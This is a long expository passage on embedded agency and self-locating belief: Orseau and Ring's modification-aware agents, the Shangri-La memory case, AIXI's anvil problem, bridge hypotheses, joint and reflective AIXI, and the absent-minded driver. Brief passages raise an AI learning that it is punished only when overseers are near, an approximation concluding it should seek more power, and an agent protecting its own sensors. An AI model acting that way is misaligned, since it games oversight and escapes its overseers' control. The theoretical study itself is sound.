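For each environment, the agent adds up the discounts for every step at which that environment would produce $m$. It divides this sum by $\Gamma$, the sum of the discounts over all steps, and multiplies the result by the environment's prior weight $w_q$. The agent's probability of being in an environment is that environment's share of the total across all environments. The agent needs the discounts because it could be at any of infinitely many steps, and equal weights could not add up to one.

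Suppose the discount at step $t$ is $2^{-t}$, counting from step 1, and two environments have equal prior weights. One shows memory $m$ at every step, so its discounts add up to $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \cdots = 1$. The other shows $m$ only at step 3, where the discount is 1/8. An agent that finds $m$ in its memory should therefore favour the first environment by 8 to 1, which gives it a probability of 8/9.

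This can make an agent too suspicious. A memory that works properly grows one entry at a time, so each version of the log appears only once. A stuck memory shows the same log at every step. The table gives the odds in favour of the stuck memory if the two environments have equal priors.

| Step at which a working memory would show this log | Odds with discount $2^{-t}$ | Odds with discount $0.9^{t}$ |
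|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 26 to 1 |
| 30 | about a billion to 1 | 212 to 1 |

The longer the log, the more the agent suspects it, even though nothing in the log is odd. Designers can offset this by giving a stuck memory a low prior. If the cleaning robot uses a prior of 1 per cent and a discount of $2^{-t}$, its probability that the memory is stuck is 0.07 when its log would normally appear at step 3, but 0.91 when the log would normally appear at step 10. With a discount of $0.9^t$, the probability at step 10 is 0.21.

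The discount can therefore change what the robot does. Suppose the log at step 10 contains a record of a clean room, and the room really is clean if the memory works but is as likely to be dirty as clean if the memory is stuck. Stopping in a dirty room loses 20 points, and cleaning once more before stopping loses 3. The robot with the steeper discount expects to lose 9.1 points by stopping, so it cleans. The other expects to lose 2.1, so it stops. (Going to look at the room first would not help a robot with a stuck memory, because it would forget what it saw and go to look again.)

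Orseau and Ring acknowledge the preference for early steps and say some preference of this kind is unavoidable. They suggest an alternative discount, $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number $t$. This discount is as close as possible to treating all steps equally.

### The agent's own past actions

The calculation becomes circular when the agent's actions affect its memory. To choose an action, the agent needs to know how it will act later, when a new memory has replaced its present one. It will then have to work out how it could have reached that point, which depends on how it acts now. AIXI avoids this problem because it takes its past as known.

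Orseau and Ring get round the problem by averaging over every sequence of actions that the agent could have taken, whatever its policy:

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_t\frac{\gamma_t}{|A|^t}\,\bigl|\{a_{1:t}: q(a_{1:t})_t=m\}\bigr|$$

The last factor counts the action sequences of length $t$ after which environment $q$ produces memory $m$, and $|A|^t$ is the total number of sequences of that length. They say this probability can be used to write AIXI-like equations for the best policy.

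The agent in effect treats its own past actions as coin tosses. Suppose it can go left or right, and the discount is again $2^{-t}$. An environment that shows $m$ at step 3 whatever the agent does counts for 1/8. An environment that shows $m$ at step 3 only if all three actions were "left" counts for 1/64, because only one of the eight possible action sequences meets the condition. But if the agent's program always makes it go left, it was certain to see $m$ in both environments and has no good reason to favour either.

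One of Orseau and Ring's examples raises the same problem. Their "copycat" environment sets the agent's memory to the exact sequence of its past actions, which makes it a simple model of an accurate log. A "static" environment always shows one fixed string. Suppose the agent's memory contains 20 actions with no pattern to them. The static environment's program must contain the whole string, which gives it a prior of about $2^{-20}$. The copycat's program is short, but only one action sequence in $2^{20}$ would have produced this log, and the discount for step 20 divides its weight by another $2^{20}$. The agent therefore favours the static environment by at least a million to one.

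If the agent could use knowledge of its own policy, it might reach the opposite conclusion. A fixed string with no pattern would match 20 choices between two actions only about one time in a million, so a match would be strong evidence that the log is accurate. This is a probabilistic version of the test in Theorem 1, and the agent loses it by averaging over all action sequences. With the flatter discount $2^{-K(t)}$, the copycat does have nearly as much weight as the static environment. Orseau and Ring accept that there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

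### The road to Shangri-La

Philosophers have argued about a similar case since 2003, when Frank Arntzenius published the story of a traveller to Shangri-La. Two paths lead there, one by the mountains and one by the sea, and the guardians toss a fair coin to decide which she takes. She keeps her memories of the journey if she goes by the mountains, but if she goes by the sea, the guardians replace them on her arrival with memories of a journey through the mountains. She knows all this before she sets out.

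Suppose the coin sends her by the mountains. She can see them on the way, so she is certain which path she is on. Arntzenius argues that once she arrives, her probability of having come by the mountains should fall to 1/2. She would have the same memories either way, so they are not evidence for either path. She can rely only on her knowledge that the coin was fair.

A modification-aware agent would agree with him, because the mountain and sea environments have equal priors and, if both journeys take the same number of steps, produce the same memory at the same step. An agent that assumes its log is accurate would remain certain that it had travelled through the mountains, and would be wrong whenever the coin toss had put it on the sea route.

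Arntzenius presented his case as a problem for conditionalization, the ordinary rule for updating beliefs. The rule never lowers a probability of 1. The traveller also learns nothing new when she arrives, because she already knew what she would remember.

The blog post *person moments make sense of anthropics* replies that Bayes' rule is enough to handle this case. It treats a past self's beliefs as one more source of information, and a person who knows that someone has tampered with her memory should allow for that. The traveller can therefore go back to the probabilities she had before the journey, instead of starting from the beliefs she had a moment ago, and update on "I now have memories of the mountains". She was certain to end up with those memories whichever path she took, so each path keeps its probability of 1/2.

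Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane also replied to Arntzenius in *Stopping to Reflect* (2004). Their analysis uses the ideas of a body of information that only grows and a "stopping time", which is a moment the agent can recognise when it comes. The traveller's information can shrink, because the guardians may erase some of it. A modification-aware agent may also lose information, and it never knows which step it has reached.

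### Reasons to stay certain

Other defenders of updating think the traveller may keep her certainty. In a 2008 talk, *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, Schwarz argues that people should not radically change their minds without relevant evidence. Schwarz agrees that the traveller can't infer her path from her memories, since she would have them whichever path she took. But she was already certain when she arrived, and nothing has happened since to count against that belief.

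He compares two robots that pick up tennis balls and put them in baskets. One keeps a basket's location in its register until it finds evidence against that location. The other overwrites its register at every instant with what its sensors detect, so it loses track of the basket as soon as it turns round to pick up a ball. The first robot does the job better.

A reader of the talk objected that the register's contents could count as present evidence, in which case the good robot also relies on what it has now. The example also involves a working register, so it shows why a robot should keep information when nobody tampers with it. The traveller, however, knows that her memory would look the same if somebody had tampered with it.

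*Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz, 2025) gives further arguments, mostly about cases where someone duplicates a person. One is a betting argument that also applies to Shangri-La. On the mountain path, the traveller would pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she went by the mountains. Once her probability that she went that way has fallen to 1/2, she would sell the ticket for 60 cents. She would lose 30 cents, and she could have predicted this when she bought the ticket.

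A traveller who stays certain can lose money in a different way. If someone offers her the same ticket for 90 cents when she arrives, she will buy it whichever way she came. Half the time she gains 10 cents and half the time she loses 90, so she loses 40 cents on average.

Schwarz also argues that the person's beliefs would predictably become less accurate. One measure of the traveller's inaccuracy is the squared gap between her probability and the truth, where 0 is a perfect score.

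| Rule for arrival | If she came by the mountains | If she came by the sea | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be certain of the mountains | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Return to 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the coin toss, returning to 1/2 is the better rule, although a traveller who is already on the mountain path would do better to stay certain. Nobody can build a traveller who compromises by staying certain only after a journey by the mountains, because the guardians make sure that she arrives in the same state either way.

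Schwarz himself comes close to this conclusion in another case. A treasure is in one of three chests, which are red, green and blue. An experimenter opens the red chest in front of a subject on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If she sees the treasure, the experimenter resets her overnight to the state she would have been in if the chest had been empty. She knows about this arrangement, and on Wednesday she remembers two empty chests no matter which chest holds the treasure.

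Some philosophers would say that only her genuine memories are evidence. On this view, if the treasure is in the blue chest, both of her memories are genuine, and she should be confident that it is there. If it is in the red chest, her memory of Monday is implanted, and her genuine memory of Tuesday rules out only the green chest, which leaves blue at 1/2. The green case works the same way. The probability of blue therefore rises from 1/3 wherever the treasure is. Schwarz points out that she could exploit this to reassure herself by asking the experimenter to use the blue chest only if a lump in her neck was harmless. She could then be sure of becoming more confident that it was harmless.

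Schwarz thinks she would ideally keep what she learned, but the resets make this impossible. He reads update rules as partial construction manuals for ideal agents, and a builder cannot make an agent's beliefs on Wednesday depend on information that the resets have removed. In his view, she should update as if she had learned nothing and keep her credence at 1/3 for each of the three chests. The same reasoning would seem to return the Shangri-La traveller's credence to 1/2. Horowitz (2025) draws a related distinction in the draft paper *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, arguing that conditionalization is a bad plan but a good disposition to have.

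### Judging each moment by itself

In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Hedden uses Shangri-La to argue that conditionalization is wrong. On his view, what people should believe at a given time depends only on their mental state at that time. The traveller's present mental state does not favour either path, so she should give each path a probability of 1/2, even though she was certain yesterday. He would replace conditionalization with a rule that bases a person's beliefs on their present total evidence.

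Hedden thinks ordinary forgetting raises the same problem. A man who eats cereal this morning will eventually forget that he did, without getting any evidence against it. Conditionalization requires him to stay certain of it for the rest of his life.

Hedden answers the betting argument by comparing the earlier and later selves to the two suspects in a prisoner's dilemma. Each makes the choice it judges best, and the result is worse for both, but neither is irrational. He thinks it begs the question to assume that two stages of one person must do better than two separate people.

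This may show that the traveller is not irrational, but it is less help to a robot's designer, who decides how the robot behaves both before and after its memory changes and bears the combined result. For the designer, the betting argument is a reason to compare the total loss under each rule, as in the examples above. In Shangri-La, that comparison can favour returning to 1/2.

Similar bets seem to support Reflection, the principle that people should defer now to the beliefs they expect to have later. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, reports that some philosophers find Reflection implausible and conclude that something must be wrong with all betting arguments of this kind. Shangri-La shows why Reflection might seem implausible. On the mountain path, the traveller expects to be only 1/2 confident on arrival that she took it, but that gives her no reason to doubt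 the mountains in front of her. Briggs wants to keep some of the betting arguments, and separates bets that reveal incoherent beliefs from those that do not.

Schwarz objects that judging each moment by itself allows too much. If one-second stages from the lives of several rational people were joined in random order, every moment of the resulting creature's life would pass the test. He also thinks the view misinterprets conditionalization. The rule governs how beliefs change, so it does not require people to look up their old beliefs and decide whether to adopt them.

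### Evidence that stays in memory

Weatherson (2015) argues in *Memory, Belief and Time* that a fact a person has learned can remain part of their evidence for years, without their having to infer it again from how their memory seems now. They lose it only if they forget it or get a good reason to doubt their memory. The Shangri-La traveller has such a reason, because the guardians warned her and she would have false memories if the coin had landed the other way.

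He then changes the story so that travellers choose between two spreads, Vegemite and Marmite, before they set out. Those who choose Vegemite go by the mountains, and nobody alters their memories. For those who choose Marmite, the coin toss decides the route. If they go by the sea, the guardians give them false memories of choosing Vegemite, of always having preferred it, and of travelling by the mountains.

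Sati chose Vegemite, and she hears about the false memories when she arrives. Joe chose Marmite, went by the sea, and now seems to remember everything Sati remembers. Weatherson thinks Sati still knows how she got there and has no reason to doubt her memory, while Joe should not be very confident.

A modification-aware agent could not treat Sati and Joe differently, because they have the same memory. It would work out how often such memories are true. If one traveller in ten chooses Marmite, 90 in 100 arrive with true memories of choosing Vegemite and 5 with false ones, so both should be about 95 per cent confident. If half choose Marmite, the figure is 67 per cent. Weatherson rejects this approach. He thinks Sati should consider tampering improbable because she knows she chose Vegemite, and that it would be a mistake to use probabilities to decide what she knows.

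His view describes Sati's knowledge, but a designer can't build it into an agent that can rely only on its present memory, because any program that made Sati confident would make Joe equally confident.

Weatherson has a stronger argument against requiring people to prove that their memory is reliable before they use it. Any evidence about its past performance would have to come from memory. A modification-aware agent avoids this circle because its trust in its memory comes from the prior weights it assigns to environments. But it still has to rely on those weights and on the program that uses them, which an environment might also be able to change.

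Weatherson also imagines that the Shangri-La traveller wears a hidden camera while a friend watches the pictures on a distant screen. The guardians can't alter the friend's memory, so the friend can be sure of the path even if the traveller can't. If the friend's reports are right 99 times in 100 whichever path the traveller took, a report of "mountains" would raise the traveller's probability that she came through the mountains from 1/2 to 0.99. A robot could get the same benefit from a second log that the environment can't rewrite, as long as it acts on what it reads there before something changes its memory again.

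## Agents that treat themselves as part of the world they model

A second log helps only an agent that can doubt the first one, and many agents can't. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) uses an example to illustrate the limits of Cartesian agents, which stand outside their environment. An agent, Alice, and an environment, Everett, take turns printing bits for each other to read. Alice can consider any computable rule that Everett might use to pick the next bit, but not the possibility that Everett might write on her private work tape or smash her, so she cannot represent a pill that erases her memories.

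AIXI is in Alice's position, but it can represent more faults than this might suggest.

| Fault | What AIXI can consider |
|---|---|
| The camera shows a false picture | A program that outputs false pictures |
| The robot's arm goes left when the robot chooses right | A program that swaps the two actions |
| The inputs stop for good | A program that stops producing output |
| Damage makes the robot choose badly from now on | Only a program that overrides good choices with bad ones |
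| Somebody has changed an entry in the record | Nothing |

If a damaged circuit turns every command into "left" from step 718 onwards, AIXI can represent this with a program that ignores AIXI's actions from that step and moves the robot left. It can represent damage to its own reasoning only in the same way, as a change in how the environment responds to its actions. AIXI plans as though it will always remember everything and choose the best action, because its formula takes a maximum at every future step using the complete record up to that step.

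Suppose one of two rooms is dirty and the cleaning robot knows which. It earns 10 points for cleaning the dirty room and has time to enter only one. It loses 2 points if it takes the long way. A shortcut carries no penalty but passes a strong magnet that erases the robot's record of which room is dirty, so it has to guess. The robot therefore scores 8 points by the long way and an average of 5 by the shortcut. A robot that assumes its memory will stay intact expects 10 points from the shortcut and takes it. It would avoid the magnet only if it expected a lower score for some other reason, such as a belief that magnets interfere with its wheels and send it to a random room. Once past the magnet, it would treat whatever remained of its memory as its complete history.

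### Learning about a world that contains the learner

AIXI learns by Solomonoff induction, which weighs computable environments by simplicity. An agent inside its environment has a harder problem, because the world it has to learn about also computes it. Soares calls this problem naturalised induction, and in 2015 he listed three open questions about it.

One question is which environments the agent should consider. Almost all programs contain no copy of the agent, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain one. The set of environments also has to include the real world, whatever its physics turns out to be. Scientists once thought the world was Newtonian, so designers should not assume that today's theories are correct.

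Another question is how to score the agent. A Solomonoff inductor is scored on predicting the next bit, but an embedded agent could also build a new sensor or make its surroundings easier to predict, and it is unclear whether either should count as success. The last question is how much weight to give each environment. Simpler environments should get more, but simplicity is hard to define for a set of "possible realities".

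An inductor that considers only small environments still cannot model a world that contains it. Soares describes one that examines only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. With $l=20$ and $t=1{,}000$, there are about a million such programs, and simulating them all could take a billion steps per turn. Any environment that contains the inductor must carry out those steps too, which puts it far over the limit of 1,000, so the inductor assigns zero probability to its own existence. Raising the limits also increases the computation the inductor needs, so an environment containing it always exceeds them. Soares concludes that embedded agents must be able to reason about environments they cannot compute.

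His Heating Up game shows how an agent's own computation can affect the outcome. A box contains ten prizes. The agent can easily take one, or it can take all ten by cracking the box open, which requires a very large amount of computation. The box has a thermometer and destroys all ten prizes if the agent gives off too much heat.

If $q$ is the chance of overheating, trying to crack the box is worth $10(1-q)$ points, which is more than 1 whenever $q$ is below 0.9. But AIXI's formula doesn't include $q$. In the formula, the environment responds only to the agent's actions, not to the calculation used to choose them, so AIXI would expect 10 points even if the calculation were certain to destroy the prizes.

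Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist who works on AIXI, considers this kind of case far-fetched. He suggests that a practical version of AIXI could choose its computations the way it chooses actions, observe the results, and learn which computations generate too much heat.

### Bridge hypotheses

A robot's data might be a grid of colours, while its theory of the world describes lenses, circuits and atoms. To test the theory against the data, the robot needs a rule that connects them, which Bensinger calls a bridge hypothesis. AIXI's rule is fixed, because AIXI always perceives whatever the environment program outputs. Bensinger wants agents to be uncertain about the rule and to revise it as they learn.

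His example is Cai, an agent in a world of black, white and grey tiles that perceives the tiles around it as cyan, yellow and magenta. One hypothesis has complicated laws for how the tiles change and a simple bridge, in which black always looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. Another has simpler laws but adds an exception to the bridge: grey tiles to the north look cyan, as if they were black, which in effect means that Cai's northern sensor is faulty. Both hypotheses can fit everything Cai has seen so far but predict different future observations.

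Suppose the first hypothesis needs 40 bits for its laws and 10 for its bridge, while the second, in which the sensor is faulty, needs 30 and 15. If every extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, Cai should favour the second by 32 to 1. But if its designers count each bit of the bridge twice, to discourage complicated accounts of its senses, both totals come to 60 and Cai is undecided. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* warns that designers might get this balance wrong. If bridges added nothing to a hypothesis's total, an agent could believe that the universe is a single apricot and link each of the apricot's atoms to a different experience.

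Like a POMDP's observation model, bridge hypotheses connect states of the world to sensor readings, but they also treat the agent's sensors, beliefs and goals as physical parts of the world that can break. Suppose an agent called Cai wants as many grey tiles as possible and knows that its perceptions depend on a tile on its left side. Cai then has a reason to protect that tile, because if it were lost, Cai's beliefs would no longer match its surroundings and it would produce fewer grey tiles. Cai can also consider that an anvil might destroy the sensor and end its perceptions.

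Bridge hypotheses could cover memory in the same way. The cleaning robot might suppose that its record of step 3 is whatever certain memory cells contain now, and that a magnet can change those cells. It could then treat the record as a reading that might be false. However, Bensinger says that how bridge hypotheses should work, even in principle, is an open problem. A later theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, also addresses naturalised induction. Its co-author Vanessa Kosoy explains it in episode 14 of the AXRP podcast (2022).

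### The anvil problem

AIXI has no hypothesis in which its reasoning happens on a computer in the room. Critics worry that an AIXI-like robot might therefore drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger's dialogue between a critic and an imaginary defender, argues that AIXI cannot expect to die. If AIXI had learned that grit on its camera lens blurs its view, it might even expect to see better after smashing the camera.

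But AIXI can expect its inputs to end. Some of the programs it uses to model the world stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one. Some theorists interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, that estimate is 3 per cent. AIXI assigns zero reward to the time after its inputs end, so no future is worse than death if rewards range from 0 to 1, and none is better if they range from −1 to 0.

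It is less clear whether AIXI would connect death with the anvil before dropping it. AIXI's defenders say that any learner, including a person, might fail to make this connection in time, and that knowing its own algorithm would not help. The critic in Bensinger's dialogue answers that people can watch what happens to others and conclude that the same would happen to them. AIXI can learn that other robots stop moving when crushed, but it cannot conclude that it is one of those robots. It could still generalize this pattern to the body it controls, so the difference may matter less than the critic suggests.

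The defender suggests attaching a scanner that reports the state of the robot's memory chips. AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output. But it would still assume that it will choose its next action using its complete record, so it would not expect damage to the chips to corrupt its memories.

Supervisors could also punish AIXI whenever it came close to danger, and engineers could make small, safe changes to its hardware, such as using a magnet to slow its right arm. AIXI generalises very well, so it might learn to avoid hazards it had never met. The critic objects that AIXI would learn what its supervisors consider dangerous, which may differ from what is actually dangerous. AIXI might also notice that it is punished only when someone is near the button. And this kind of training is a poor way to teach AIXI about tampering that erases its memory of being tampered with.

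According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil, arguing that people who believed in a separate soul mostly managed fine. Others reply that people also feel pain, and that those who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly. Wyeth agrees that a substitute for pain would be wise, and points out that designers could provide one through the reward signal.

The researcher Paul Christiano has a different concern, that AIXI might learn enough physics to explain the robot's movements by the computer inside it. Under that explanation, the actions AIXI selects make no difference, because the computer would have moved the robot anyway. AIXI's decisions would then depend on whichever strange hypotheses still gave its actions some effect, and its behaviour could become erratic.

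Wyeth replies that every program in AIXI's mixture receives the actions as a free input. A program can therefore model the arm as doing whatever AIXI chose and predict its movements perfectly. A program based on physics has to compute what AIXI will choose, which no program can always do. If the physics program gives each actual movement a probability of 0.9, then after 1,000 movements the first program has gained enough weight to make up for being 152 bits longer. This reply is weaker for a real robot, which would use a computable approximation of AIXI. A physics program could then predict the robot's choices perfectly, though the robot might not have time to run that program.

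Wyeth also argues that hypotheses in which actions make no difference cancel out, because they add the same value to every action. But then the remaining hypotheses determine the agent's choice, which is what worries Christiano.

### Actions the agent did not choose

Suppose engineers use electrodes to make the robot drop a cup it would otherwise have held. AIXI's basic definition doesn't specify what it should do after an action it would never have chosen. The simplest extension records the drop as one of AIXI's own actions and plans from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a friend who has been playing badly. The friend's mistakes aren't evidence about the rules of the game, and in the same way, the robot learns nothing about how electrodes affect its choices.

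Wyeth's off-policy version of AIXI ignores the recorded actions. It goes through its recorded percepts and works out what it would have chosen at each step:

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's deterministic rule for choosing actions, $e$ is a percept and $a^*$ is a recalculated action. The agent then plans as though it had taken the recalculated actions. In the example, it calculates that it chose to hold the cup, but its camera shows the cup falling. A simple explanation is that electrodes can interfere with its movements. It could then infer that an anvil would interfere with them permanently, and so avoid the experiment.

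Wyeth proved that this version deals well with any corruption of its actions that a program could describe. It receives the same percepts, with the same probabilities, as an ordinary AIXI whose choices are intact but whose environment includes the corruption. His argument about the anvil is less formal, and assumes that engineers have built a very good approximation of AIXI and harmlessly tampered with its hardware before releasing it. He also warns that an approximation given more computing power might view its earlier, worse choices as corrupted and conclude that it should seek still more power.

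The off-policy version can doubt that its body did what it chose, but it still takes its recorded percepts as true. Suppose the robot that cleans after seeing dirt and otherwise waits sees dirt and starts scrubbing, and the next picture shows its arm scrubbing. An intruder then replaces the picture of dirt in the log with one that shows no dirt. The robot calculates that it must have chosen to wait, sees its arm scrubbing, and concludes that something took control of the arm. In Orseau and Ring's test from the previous section, a similar mismatch would show that the log was counterfeit.

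### Agents that predict their own actions

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study another modification, "joint AIXI", which uses a single set of hypotheses to predict both its actions and its percepts, so an action becomes evidence about the world. Suppose a robot thinks it is equally likely to have been made by either of two factories. Robots from the first factory go left nine times in ten, and robots from the second go left one time in ten. If the robot goes left, joint AIXI raises its probability for the first factory from 0.5 to 0.9. Ordinary AIXI leaves it at 0.5, because its hypotheses take the action as an input and don't predict it.

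Theorists had usually assumed without proof that joint AIXI would fail. Wyeth and Hutter found a failure in about the simplest environment possible, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole run of rewards approaches zero as the run gets longer. For instance, if it repeatedly gives the correct reward a probability of 0.9, 100 such steps reduce the probability of the whole run to less than 0.00003. Ordinary AIXI's probability for the run never falls below some fixed level, because one of its hypotheses is that the reward always equals the action.

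Normalisation fixes this. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one, and normalising them means dividing each by their total. If it gives 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.001 to the wrong one, normalisation raises the correct reward's probability to about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised version eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. So in the copying environment, the original version's lasting error is to expect that its inputs might stop, though it does learn that any reward will match the action. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

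The failure might never happen in practice. In their proof, Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks an uncomputable sequence of actions to defeat the predictor. They make this assumption because joint AIXI's real choices are too hard to compute for any of its own hypotheses to generate them. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary environments.

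Joint AIXI has hypotheses about its own behaviour, but it still plans as though it will choose the best action at every later step, so it could make the same mistake about the magnet as ordinary AIXI. Self-AIXI, a related agent that Wyeth and Hutter discuss, is uncertain about its own policy. It plans only one step ahead and relies on predictions of how it will act after that. In principle, it could predict that it will pick a room at random after passing the magnet, value the shortcut at 5 points, and take the long way.

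### Reflective oracles and embedded universes

An agent can predict itself accurately only if its hypotheses include agents like itself. AIXI's hypotheses do not, because AIXI is uncomputable and considers only environments that a program can simulate. Reflective oracles remove this mismatch. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with a probability above one half?", even if the program consults the oracle.

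A program could ask the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite. To avoid a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that threshold the rules allow either answer.

With such an oracle, a version called reflective AIXI belongs to the same class as the environments it considers, so its actions don't have to be treated as an adversary's choices. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because an algorithm can approach the answers of one such oracle if it runs for long enough. The main drawback they see is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

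Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine self-prediction with reflective oracles. Their agents' hypotheses are "universes", each of which describes the agent together with its surroundings. To guarantee that the agents' predictions converge on the truth, Meulemans and colleagues require the true universe to be among these hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth. Reflective oracles let them meet this condition while also including every computable universe.

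These agents can use what they know about themselves to learn about others, and vice versa. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. An embedded agent that knows they are copies expects the other to make the same choice, so it cooperates and gets 3 points.

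A similar inference could help with the magnet. If a cleaning robot has watched other robots of the same model pass the magnet and then wander into random rooms, it has evidence that it would do the same.

Self-prediction can therefore warn an agent that its memory is about to fail. But it does not help the agent doubt its memory afterwards if the agent still updates on its record of actions and percepts as though the record were certain. The robot can consider it likely that its universe includes a faulty memory chip and still treat its own record of step 3 as certain. To doubt that record, it would have to update on what its memory contains now, as a modification-aware agent does.

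### Letting the environment run the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring's companion to their 2012 paper on memory, puts the whole agent inside the environment. In the first stage, a separate device still runs the agent's program, but the environment can change both the program and the memory. At each step the agent proposes its next version, and the environment determines the actual one. Such an agent can in principle predict that its owners will update its code or that something will corrupt its log. But it has no guarantee of success, because for any agent there is an environment that gives that agent nothing and every other agent the maximum reward.

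In the second stage the environment runs the program too, and Orseau and Ring no longer separate actions from observations. Let $\pi_t$ be everything in the agent's part of the world at step $t$, including its code and memory. The value of what has happened before step $t$ is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next state of the agent, and $u$ and $\gamma_t$ are the utility and the discount, as before. From the programs up to some maximum length, the designers choose the starting program $\pi_1$ with the greatest value. After that, the environment determines everything that happens to the program.

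Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells, and it gets a point for each step that a pattern inside it, called its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart, so a good starting program might have to learn to avoid them.

This framework covers corrupted memory completely, since $\rho$ can include any change to any part of the agent. But the designers must supply $\rho$. Soares objects that this assumes the beliefs about the world that a theory of naturalised induction is meant to explain. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions. Orseau and Ring themselves acknowledge that people lack insight into $\rho$ for the real universe.

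The formula also ranks programs only by how well they perform, so the best one may not represent doubt at all. Suppose each stored entry has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A program that stores three copies and uses the majority value reduces the chance of error to 2.8 per cent, if the copies fail independently. This program protects the robot against a faulty memory without having any beliefs about whether its memory is faulty.

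## Not knowing which of several situations one is in

A robot's records can all be true and still fit several situations equally well. Storing three copies of every log entry can protect against false records, but it doesn't help the robot tell which of those situations it is in.

Suppose an office building has two floors with the same layout and one cleaning robot on each. The robots run the same program, and their cameras correctly show the same empty corridor. Each robot knows all this, and also knows that the kitchen is dirty on the first floor and clean on the second. It still can't tell which floor it is on, so it doesn't know whether the kitchen at the end of its corridor is dirty. Neither a better camera nor a more complete description of the building would help.

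The philosopher Adam Elga describes such cases with centred worlds in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. A possible world $w$ is a complete way everything could be. A centred world $(w,i,t)$ adds an individual $i$ and a time $t$, so it describes a complete situation someone could be in. An agent has self-locating uncertainty when it gives some probability to two or more centred worlds that share the same $w$. An agent that doubts a reading instead divides its probability between worlds where the reading is right and worlds where it is wrong.

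The agent in the four-square corridor of the first section was also unsure where it was, but its position was a fact about the world like any other, because there was only one agent and it knew how many steps it had taken. Each robot in the office building could know every such fact and still be unsure which robot it is.

An agent can also be unsure what time it is. In an example Elga takes from Robert Stalnaker, O'Leary spends the night locked in the boot of his car. He knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, everything he remembers is true, but he can't tell whether it is 1:00 or 2:00.

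Accurate memories can also mislead an agent about whom the events happened to. If engineers copy one robot's log onto another, every entry still describes a real event. The second robot makes a mistake only if it assumes that the events happened to it.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, showed that self-locating uncertainty can make a good plan conflict with an apparently good decision. In their example, a driver is trying to get home on a motorway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and the driver won't remember whether he has already passed one.

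If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to keep driving, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth 2 on average. A driver who acts on this reasoning always leaves at the first exit and gets 0.

Randomising helps. If he continues with probability $p$ each time, his average payoff is

$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

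This reaches its maximum of 4/3 when $p$ is 2/3. The coin toss helped the robot with the resetting memory for a similar reason, since both agents need to act differently in situations they cannot tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof, credited to Isbell, that a random plan can beat every fixed plan only if the agent can meet the same situation twice in one journey without recognising it.

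The conflict remains even with the random plan. Out of every 100 drivers who follow it, 100 reach the first exit and about 67 reach the second, so a driver at an exit should be 60 per cent confident that it is the first. He now considers a new value of $p$ for this exit and any later one. If $\alpha$ is his probability of being at the first exit, his average payoff is

$$\alpha(4p-3p^2)+(1-\alpha)(4-3p)$$

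With $\alpha$ at 0.6, keeping $p$ at 2/3 is worth 1.6, and switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8. But he would reason the same way at the first exit, so he would drive the whole journey with $p$ at 1/3 and average only 1.

He mistakenly combines beliefs based on one rule with payoffs based on another. A driver who continues a third of the time reaches the second exit less often, so for him $\alpha$ is 0.75. Continuing with probability 4/9 is the only rule he would not want to change once his beliefs match it, and it averages just 1.19. Making the driver's beliefs fit his rule is therefore not enough to recover the best plan.

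Piccione and Rubinstein later restated the problem in terms of a program in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). The program calculates the rational rule at each exit, and the driver then chooses whether to carry it out or to replace the program with one that always uses some other probability. If the program gives a probability of 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3, a driver who reasons as above will replace a good program with a worse one.

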